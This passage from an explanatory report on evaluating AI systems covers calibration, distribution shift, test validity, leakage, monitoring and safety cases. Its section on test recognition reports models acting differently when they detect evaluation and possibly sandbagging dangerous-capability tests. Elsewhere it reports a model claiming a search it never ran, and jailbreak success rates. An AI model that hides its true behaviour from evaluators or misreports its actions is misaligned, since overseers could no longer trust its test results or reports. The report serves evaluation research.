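The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new images. With a particular set of 99 examples, the true coverage is usually between about 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 held-out examples, for which coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

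The guarantee also does not apply to each individual or subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that coverage cannot be guaranteed for every possible input without assumptions about the data. The guarantee also fails when the data change after the engineers collect the held-out images. If fog makes the new images harder, their scores are more likely to rank near the top, but the proof assumes that all ranks are equally likely.

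Several repairs exist, each with a cost.

| Repair | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cut-off for each group | 90% coverage in every group the engineers define | Enough held-out examples of each group, and knowledge of which group a new input belongs to |
| A separate cut-off for each label | 90% coverage for every type of sign | Enough held-out examples of each label, including rare ones |
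| A score that adds up the probabilities from the likeliest label down to the correct one | Less undercoverage of hard inputs | Larger sets on average, and still no guarantee for any group |
| More weight on held-out examples that resemble the new data | Less loss of coverage when the data change | Fewer examples that effectively count, and a guarantee that is no longer exact |

Setting a separate cut-off for each of 40 types of sign would take 40,000 labelled images, at 1,000 per type. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) develops the weighted version. If the weights halve for every ten images further back in time, 99 held-out images give about as much precision as 29 equally weighted ones.

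### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each one. Researchers can combine these probabilities into a confidence score, ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. Good calibration on one of these measures doesn't imply good calibration on another, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

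Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write a particular text. When a correct answer has several common wordings, each can have a low probability because the probability is split among them. Kim and Kang (2026) showed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that an answer's probability also depends on the text before it. They took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts, without changing the answer or whether it counted as correct. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

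| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. The average token score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so the token probabilities for the same answers went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The average expected calibration error (ECE) hardly moved because the change of prompt improved calibration for some combinations and worsened it for others. Switching to another way of estimating calibration error changed the gap between the two confidence measures by only 0.005 to 0.027. A claim that models' token probabilities are better calibrated than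 their stated confidence is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the prompt.

Stated confidence works with any chat model, including those that don't show users their token probabilities. Its main weakness is that it often barely varies. Instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

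The four larger models that Ravikumar used as recommenders had the same problem when they rated their confidence in each film, toy or business. Across the 12 combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of recommended items that existed in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident on films and overconfident on toys, so no single temperature could have corrected any of them. Ravikumar thinks the models were rating how good each recommendation was rather than how likely the item was to exist.

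Ravikumar then used a conformal cut-off to discard recommendations with low confidence. The method guarantees only that the system keeps a chosen share of the real items, so the items it keeps may still include non-existent ones. In 48 trials, the share of non-existent items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of the trials it rose. The procedure worked as designed, but the confidences contained almost no information about which items existed.

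Changing the question can change a model's confidence without making that confidence more accurate. When Ravikumar's prompt referred to the catalogue of businesses, Llama 3.3 70B's average confidence rose from 75% to 86%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67% to 53%. The share of real items rose for both models, so the new prompt widened Claude's calibration gap.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires no access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree completely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with other measures for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 science questions from GPQA. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. Stated confidence did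 better for selective answering, with an AURC of 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement (lower is better). With so few questions, chance could explain all these differences. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three, and those averaged 0.92 although the model got nearly all the problems wrong.

A fourth approach is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Using this probability instead of the answer's average token probability cut the ECE of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 0.134 to 0.064. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the ECE fell only from 0.383 to 0.339, which is still very large.

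### Training and newer models

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence is penalised no more than one stated with 55%, so training does not encourage the model to express doubt. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites two recent studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. It proposes rewarding models with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success.

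Training aimed at calibration can reduce the error in a model's confidence, though the error may stay higher on kinds of questions not used in training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on other kinds. These figures use confidence taken from the ratings attached to the most common of several answers.

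The Princeton study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether newer models are better calibrated. After each task, the researchers showed the agent the record of its work and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | τ-bench (airline customer service) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models, especially Claude models | All agents severely overconfident, with modest gains in newer Claude models |
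| Discrimination | No clear improvement, and worse in some of the newest models | Generally better in recent models |
| Selective answering | Modestly useful for most models | No better than chance for most models |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On the 26 τ-bench tasks, only the confidences of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were even modestly useful for selective answering.

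Grading errors can also make a model look overconfident. When the researchers removed the τ-bench tasks with known faults, calibration improved more than any other measure they examined, because some confident, correct solutions had been marked wrong due to faulty answer keys.

Higher accuracy could explain part of the improvement on GAIA. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 if it succeeds on 60% of tasks and 0.05 if it succeeds on 90%. It is much better calibrated at the higher success rate, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. A company couldn't use that confidence to decide which refunds a person should check. Even a useful rating would come too late to stop a mistaken refund if the agent gave it only after finishing the task, as in this study.

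## Whether test results hold for the system in use

An interval or a failure limit applies only to the system that was tested and to inputs like those in the test. After release, people send different inputs, and the developer may change the system. The test may also have measured the wrong property, the training data may have included the answers, or the model may have detected that it was being tested. Any of these can make a correctly calculated score an inaccurate measure of how the system performs in use.

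### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a road-sign classifier is right on 95% of easy images, taken in clear daylight, and on 60% of hard ones, taken in fog or darkness. If 10% of the test images are hard, its test accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%. If half the images in use are hard, its accuracy in use is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%, although its accuracy on each kind of image is unchanged.

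Engineers who know the mix of groups in use can correct the test score by reweighting. They multiply each test result by its group's share in use, divided by that group's share in the test.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 900 | 100 |
| Correct | 855 | 60 |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Correct after weighting | 475 | 300 |

The weighted total is 775 out of 1,000, or 77.5%. The 95% interval widens from about ±1.7 to ±4.9 percentage points because half of the estimate now depends on only 100 images.

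When inputs differ in too many ways to sort into groups, engineers can train a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from inputs in use. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives an image a probability s of coming from use, that image's weight is s/(1 − s). In this example, s is 5/6 for a hard image, which gives the same weight of 5.

Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each group is the same in use as in the test. It fails if the hard images in the test show fog and those in use show snow, and it can't weight a kind of input that the test never included.

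Any estimate of accuracy without new labels needs an assumption of this sort, because the new images and the classifier's answers alone are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose a filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages, and 10% of the test messages are spam. The filter flags 13.5% of the test messages and classifies 94.5% of them all correctly. After release, it flags 30.5% of messages.

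| Assumption | What stays the same | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: only the amount of spam has changed | The filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages | 93.5% |
| Covariate shift: only the mix of messages has changed | 66.7% of flagged messages are spam, and 98.8% of the others are legitimate | 89.0% |

Under label shift, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the new share of spam as (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 30%. A third method uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy, which assumes the model is still calibrated on the new inputs. The unlabelled messages can't show which assumption is right, but labelling about 300 of them would usually be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 93.5% from one of 89.0%.

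Guerriero cites earlier research in which the accuracy of a broad range of models fell by up to 15% on completely new data. Part of such a drop can come from developers' use of the test set during training, so changed inputs may not explain all of it.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by taking test inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Model graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates after release.

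One of OpenAI's usual tests uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time. The simulation had less of an advantage over a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the real rate than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no more accurate overall.

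To estimate how much of the error came from the changed mix of conversations, the researchers also ran the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release instead of GPT-5.2's. This changed the simulated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The larger errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. The study excluded business accounts, programming work and conversations with attachments, where the mix may change more.

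Outside researchers don't have these records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### When the test measures something else

A test is valid if its score reflects the property people draw conclusions about. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis compares safety tests to laboratory experiments and asks what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. One of her examples is the claim that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, based on evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells could also contain less because they break the protein down faster.

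The format of a test can cause the same kind of error. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 60% on open questions and 70% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, even the arrangement of the options can change a result.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Refusal rate is a common substitute, but a model that refuses every question about suicide would score 100% while failing people in crisis who need support and a referral to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals separately, for the same reason that evaluating a verifier requires both its sensitivity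 and its specificity.

Single-prompt tests can also miss harmful requests that a user approaches gradually, so that no single message looks dangerous. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam that the user presents as help for a widowed relative seeking a financially secure partner. Anthropic tests for this by having another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. If any answer is inappropriate, the whole conversation counts as a failure.

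Under that rule, conversation length alone can greatly change the result. If every reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, a single-prompt test gives a safety score of 98%, but only 67% of 20-reply conversations contain no harmful reply. Persistent pressure can also raise the chance of harm from one reply to the next. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open models gave safe responses 85–100% of the time at the first turn, and failures appeared as the conversations continued. The users in these tests were deliberately hostile, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary long conversations. Simulated users can also differ from real ones, so the mix of inputs in the test may again differ from the mix in use.

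A success rate can obscure which failures matter, because it counts a wrong charge or refund the same as a badly formatted answer. Researchers at Princeton University read the full records of agents on the airline customer-service tasks and found that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method in which an organisation designs its tests around its own objectives. This helps it choose relevant tests, but the strongest evidence that a test is valid is that its scores predict what happens in use. The prompts in Williams and colleagues' comparison poorly predicted changes in everyday misbehaviour, though they remain useful for finding failures under stress.

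### When the answers were in the training data

A model that saw test questions during training can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. If its true success rate is θ and it always answers leaked questions correctly, leaking a share c of the questions raises its expected score to

θ + c(1 − θ).

If a system's true accuracy is 60%, but a quarter of the test questions leaked and it answers all of those correctly, it scores 70%. Evaluators can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores, but this takes many new questions. With 500 old questions and 100 new ones, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±10 points, so even a ten-point gap could be due to chance.

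Answers can also leak during the test if an agent can search the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after improved software detected more cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. Three newly detected cases lowered one score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The correction covers only the cases the software detected.

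Withheld test sets prevent most leaks by keeping the questions from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one such effort, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. Researchers contribute unpublished data, and developers can volunteer their models for testing on it. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. The first of its four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance in other uses.

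A withheld set also becomes less reliable if developers can submit many versions and keep the best score. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 70% and take a 400-question test. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best will score about 74% on average. Organisers can limit submissions or replace questions regularly. Keeping the answer key hidden also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes.

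### When the model recognises the test

A language model may recognize that a situation is artificial and behave differently than it would in use. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in OpenAI's tests and in real conversations, using GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
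| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests only | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how its overseers will judge it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The percentages in the first row measure how easy the tests are to recognise, not how often the model noticed during the task. The figures in the second row may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its safety argument the possibility that recognition is more common than the company believes.

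If a model recognises a share r of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

m = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀,

where m₁ is the rate when it recognises the test and m₀ the rate when it doesn't. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and never in those it recognises. If it recognises 80% of them, the rate in the others is 5%, and if it recognises 95%, the rate is 20%. The same result of 1% is therefore compatible with very different behaviour in use. The calculation also assumes that the tests it recognises are otherwise like the rest, which may not be true.

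Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models' behavior in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behavior in comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

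The models' success seems to depend more on the purpose they attributed to the test than on whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for an attack. Some cases could have been both more confusing and harder, which would also explain the difference, so Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

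The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, which may explain some of the gap. The gap also varied too much between models to correct by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was a better guide to how models ranked than to their actual rates.

A model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case a low score would not show that it lacks them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible, whether a person tells the model to do badly or the model chooses to.

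The main remedy is to make tests more like real use. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, all three measures in the table were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Tasks with tools are harder to imitate because another model has to invent the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge that saw a real and a simulated record side by side mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A more capable model may still detect differences that this judge missed, so developers have to repeat the check for each new model.

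### When the system served is not the system tested

Developers test one combination of model weights (the numbers learned in training), instructions, tools and controlling software, but may deploy another. For example, a provider may save money by compressing a model, storing its weights with fewer digits. Suppose compression changes 4% of answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right. The score stays the same although 8% of the answers have changed, and the new mistakes may be more serious than the old ones. Comparing the two versions question by question would reveal these changes.

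Changing a setting can have a large effect even when the weights stay the same. Cisco, which sells security products, reports that its multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on.

A model's earlier test results may also not hold once it can call tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a test of five models on 2,304 prompts. The models often refused an unsafe request in conversation but carried it out when they could call a tool. In some cases they carried out as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in conversation. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside software for scientific work. Several large increases in attack success coincided with lower refusal rates.

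Small differences in software can make a forecast very inaccurate. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service. Developers can avoid many such errors by running final tests through the same software, settings and instructions that customers will use.

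Outsiders usually can't inspect a service, but they can compare its answers with those of the model the provider claims to run. If the weights are public, they can run their own copy, send the same prompts to both with the same settings, and test whether the answers have the same distribution. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a compressed version 50% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of detecting the substitution depends on how many answers they collect.

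| Answers from each source | Chance of detecting the substitution | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 70% |
| 400 | 82% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | under 1% |

Testers don't know which prompts will reveal a substitution, so they use many and combine the results. With 20 prompts, each answered 100 times by each source, the chance of detection is about 99% if the two versions differ by ten points on every prompt. If they differ by that much on only two prompts, the chance falls to about 16%. Someone who ran this test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from a genuine service.

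Rounding on different hardware can shift the answers slightly, and a large enough test would detect this, so a detected difference doesn't show that the service is worse. If the weights are secret, outsiders have no genuine copy and can compare the service only with its own earlier answers. That comparison reveals a change but not whether the service was genuine at the start. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so the prompts should resemble ordinary use.

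### Checks after release

The most direct check after release is to regularly label a random sample of real inputs. Suppose the road-sign classifier starts with an accuracy of 91.5%, and engineers label 200 images a week. They would expect 17 wrong answers a week, and they raise an alarm if there are 29 or more.

| Accuracy in use | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
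| 91.5% (no change) | 0.3% | about 300 weeks |
| 89.5% | 5% | about 21 weeks |
| 85% | 61% | under 2 weeks |
| 77.5% | over 99% | 1 week |

The fall to 77.5% in the earlier example would show up at once, but a drop of two percentage points would typically go unnoticed for about five months. If the classifier handled 10,000 images a day, it would make about 29,000 extra mistakes in that time.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting drops sooner. Each week, the engineers subtract 17 from the number of wrong answers, subtract another two to allow for chance, and add the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, they reset it to zero. An alarm at a total of about 16 would catch the two-point drop after eight or nine weeks on average, with false alarms roughly as rare as before. The time experts need to label the images adds to the delay.

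Alarms that need no labels can react faster. A rise in the share of hard images from 10% to 50% would be obvious after a few dozen images. But these alarms also go off when the inputs change harmlessly, and they miss cases where the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed, such as when a new law changes the answers to tax questions. Guerriero compared automatic checks of image classifiers with human labelling of samples and found that labelling cost more but gave estimates closer to the true accuracy. The thesis proposes using both, with automatic checks running continuously and people labelling samples in each development cycle.

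Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of this. Engineers therefore need several weeks of data to set a sensible alarm threshold.

Monitoring, like testing, can easily miss rare failures. OpenAI adds that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, observers cannot see what the model would have done next.

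New weights, compression, a new system prompt or tool, and a new group of users all justify retesting without waiting for an alarm. After a small change, engineers can start by running the old and new versions on the same recent inputs and labelling the answers that differ. If the test set lacks kinds of input that now occur, engineers need to add new items, because reweighting the existing ones can't fill the gap. They also have to audit the grader again from time to time, because a fall in its specificity would raise the measured pass rate and make the system appear to have improved.

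## How evidence is combined into a case for deployment

An assurance case combines evidence into one argument that a system is fit to deploy, and explains why each piece supports that conclusion. No single measurement is enough to show this. A classifier that scores 98.5% in a test may still be unfit if the test images differ from those it will process once deployed, if the grader missed half the mistakes, or if the application requires 99.9%.

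*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. A list of completed tests is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why those tests are enough.

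Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. The top claim splits into sub-claims, which split again until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also use side-claims in their argument templates for autonomous vehicles, written for Britain's defence research laboratory. A side-claim explains why the evidence or sub-claims justify the claim above them. Authors often leave side-claims out of summary diagrams but have to state and defend them in a real case.

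### A small case for a road-sign classifier

Suppose a carmaker wants to show drivers the current speed limit on a dashboard display. A classifier reads the signs from a camera, and the display does not control the car. The top claim is that the classifier misreads at most 3% of speed-limit signs in daylight on one country's main roads, and that this is good enough for the display. To test it, engineers run a program, called the verifier, that compares each reading with an official register of signs.

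| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate of 3% is tolerable | A study of what drivers do when the display is wrong | Drivers can see the signs themselves |
| The test signs resemble those in use | One sign from each of 2,000 randomly chosen journeys | The journeys cover the roads, seasons and hours in the top claim |
| The verifier rejects few readings | It rejected 30 of the 2,000 | A random sample supports an upper limit |
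| The verifier catches most mistakes | It rejected 180 of 200 readings that experts knew to be wrong | The 200 resemble the classifier's usual mistakes |
| The tested system is the one on sale | The test used the production camera, processor and software | Engineers compared the files and settings |

The third and fourth claims together limit the true error rate. The 95% interval for the rejection rate has an upper end of 2.1%, and the interval for the verifier's specificity has a lower end of 85%. If the verifier catches at least 85% of mistakes, the true error rate is at most 2.1%/0.85, or about 2.5%, which meets the requirement. Any correct readings that the verifier wrongly rejected would make the true rate lower. If the verifier had caught 120 of the 200 known mistakes instead of 180, the limit from the same test would have been 4.0%, and the case would have failed even with the same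 classifier.

### AMLAS

The example does not show how engineers should choose the sub-claims. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure with a ready-made argument for each stage.

| Stage | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the machine learning component |
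| Safety requirements | That measurable requirements for the model capture those safety requirements |
| Data management | That the data are adequate for development and verification |
| Model learning | That the type of model, its settings and the development process are appropriate |
| Model verification | That the model meets each requirement on inputs its developers have not used |
| Deployment | That the whole system still meets its safety requirements with the model installed |

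For example, a car may have to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. This could become a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Engineers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, and the verification must be sufficiently independent of development. The engineers keep a log of how they kept the verification data hidden from the developers. They can use tests, formal proofs or both, but they must explain what a proof means in practice. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof about tiny changes to the pixels of one image gives little information about how the network will perform in rain.

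AMLAS assumes that engineers already have a description of the system and its surroundings, and safety requirements from a separate analysis of the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable. It is mainly for models trained once on labelled data. Engineers must develop their own arguments that the test platform matches the one in use and that the mathematical model in a proof matches the trained network. Rounding and software differences between the model and the network can invalidate a proof's result. The guide illustrates its stages with published systems, such as one that refers patients with eye disease and was compared with eight specialists. It describes full case studies as planned, so it does not show that the procedure makes systems safer.

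### Weighting robustness by how the system is used

A proof or robustness test covers the neighbourhood of one input, whereas a deployment claim concerns all the inputs a system will meet. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, connect the two. Their reliability model divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates two numbers for each: the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong, λᵢ, and the probability Opᵢ that the next input in use falls in that cell. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

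λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

Suppose a classifier's inputs are divided into three cells with error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and that 70%, 25% and 5% of the inputs it receives in use fall into those cells, respectively. The weighted error rate is 0.07% + 0.25% + 0.5% = 0.82%. An unweighted average, which ignores the operational profile, would be 3.7%.

Each cell must be small enough that every input in it has the same correct label, so the researchers measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that. They also need data that represent real use, and they assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. For photographs, there are far too many cells to check them all, so the researchers compress each image to a handful of numbers, use these to estimate how common such images are, and test a random selection of cells.

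The method was tested on artificial two-dimensional data, standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, a simulated underwater inspection vehicle, and a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. On the artificial data, the estimates were lower than the ordinary test error.

| Artificial data set | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
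| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points came from the operational profile, both columns would estimate the same quantity, so the gaps between them are a reason for caution. One likely cause is that the method labels cells without data by a vote among the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no mistakes there. The largest gap is on the sparse data, where this would happen most often.

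The model showed a trade-off in using adversarial training on the ground vehicle. This training makes a network more robust to small changes in its input, and it improved the estimated reliability in the other image trials. But it cut the ground vehicle's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

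An estimate like this can support one claim in an assurance case or supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference, but it can't establish how low the error rate needs to be. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers listed what could go wrong and drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. They proposed using human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for acceptable risk, but noted that the target might be impossible to set because of a lack of records on how often people fail at the task.

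### How small doubts add up

The road-sign case needs all five of its sub-claims to be true. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, her confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If they are related, the chance that at least one is false still can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so her confidence in all five is at least 0.75.

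The lower limit holds however the claims depend on one another, but only if each 0.95 is right, and one mistaken assumption can undermine all five estimates. Suppose staff cleaned the test cars' cameras every morning, and nobody considered that customers would not. With dirty lenses, the signs in use would look different from the test signs, the classifier would make more mistakes, and the verifier might miss more of them. The display could be wrong for hours at a time, which the study of drivers never examined, and the camera on sale would no longer match the one in the test.

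If the assessor now thinks there is a 20% chance that dirty lenses make all five claims false, her confidence in each claim falls to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Her confidence in the whole case falls to 0.8 × 0.77, or about 0.62. More test images from the same clean cars would not raise her confidence in the case much.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for such assumptions part of writing the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's three stages. The people writing the case first build an argument in which the sub-claims and side-claim, if true, guarantee the claim above them. They then look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they list the remaining doubts and decide whether the risk from each is acceptable.

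At the bottom of the tree, the assessor has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as true. A high probability is not enough, because she may have held it before seeing the evidence. A test that raises her confidence from 90% to 92% adds little, while one that raises it from 30% to 85% adds a lot. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares the probability after the evidence with the probability before it, either as a difference or as the logarithm of their ratio.

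The same reasoning shows why varied evidence is valuable. Suppose an assessor is 60% confident in a classifier after one test and is considering a second, which a good classifier would pass 95% of the time. If the second test closely resembles the first, a bad classifier that passed the first might pass again 90% of the time, and a pass would raise her confidence only to 61%. If the second test is so different that a bad classifier would pass it 20% of the time, a pass would raise her confidence to 88%.

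Defeaters can attack a case at different points.

| Defeater | What it challenges | Example from the road-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Customers' cars misread 6% of signs in a trial |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | The official register of signs is two years out of date |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The 200 mistakes in the audit were easier to catch than the classifier's usual ones |

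While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. If investigation shows that the defeater is wrong, the claim counts as supported again. If the defeater is right, the developers have to change the system or the argument. A minor doubt can remain, but someone has to assess the risk and accept it explicitly.

### A trial on a cyber-misuse argument

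Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an "inability" argument, which holds that an AI model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm. The top-level claim was that releasing the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk. They thought such an argument could be adequate for the models of the time but expected more capable models to need arguments about safeguards or trustworthiness.

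Part of the template concerns new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The researchers expanded this part into a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They gave each step an invented probability to see how confidence would combine.

| Step | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
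|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

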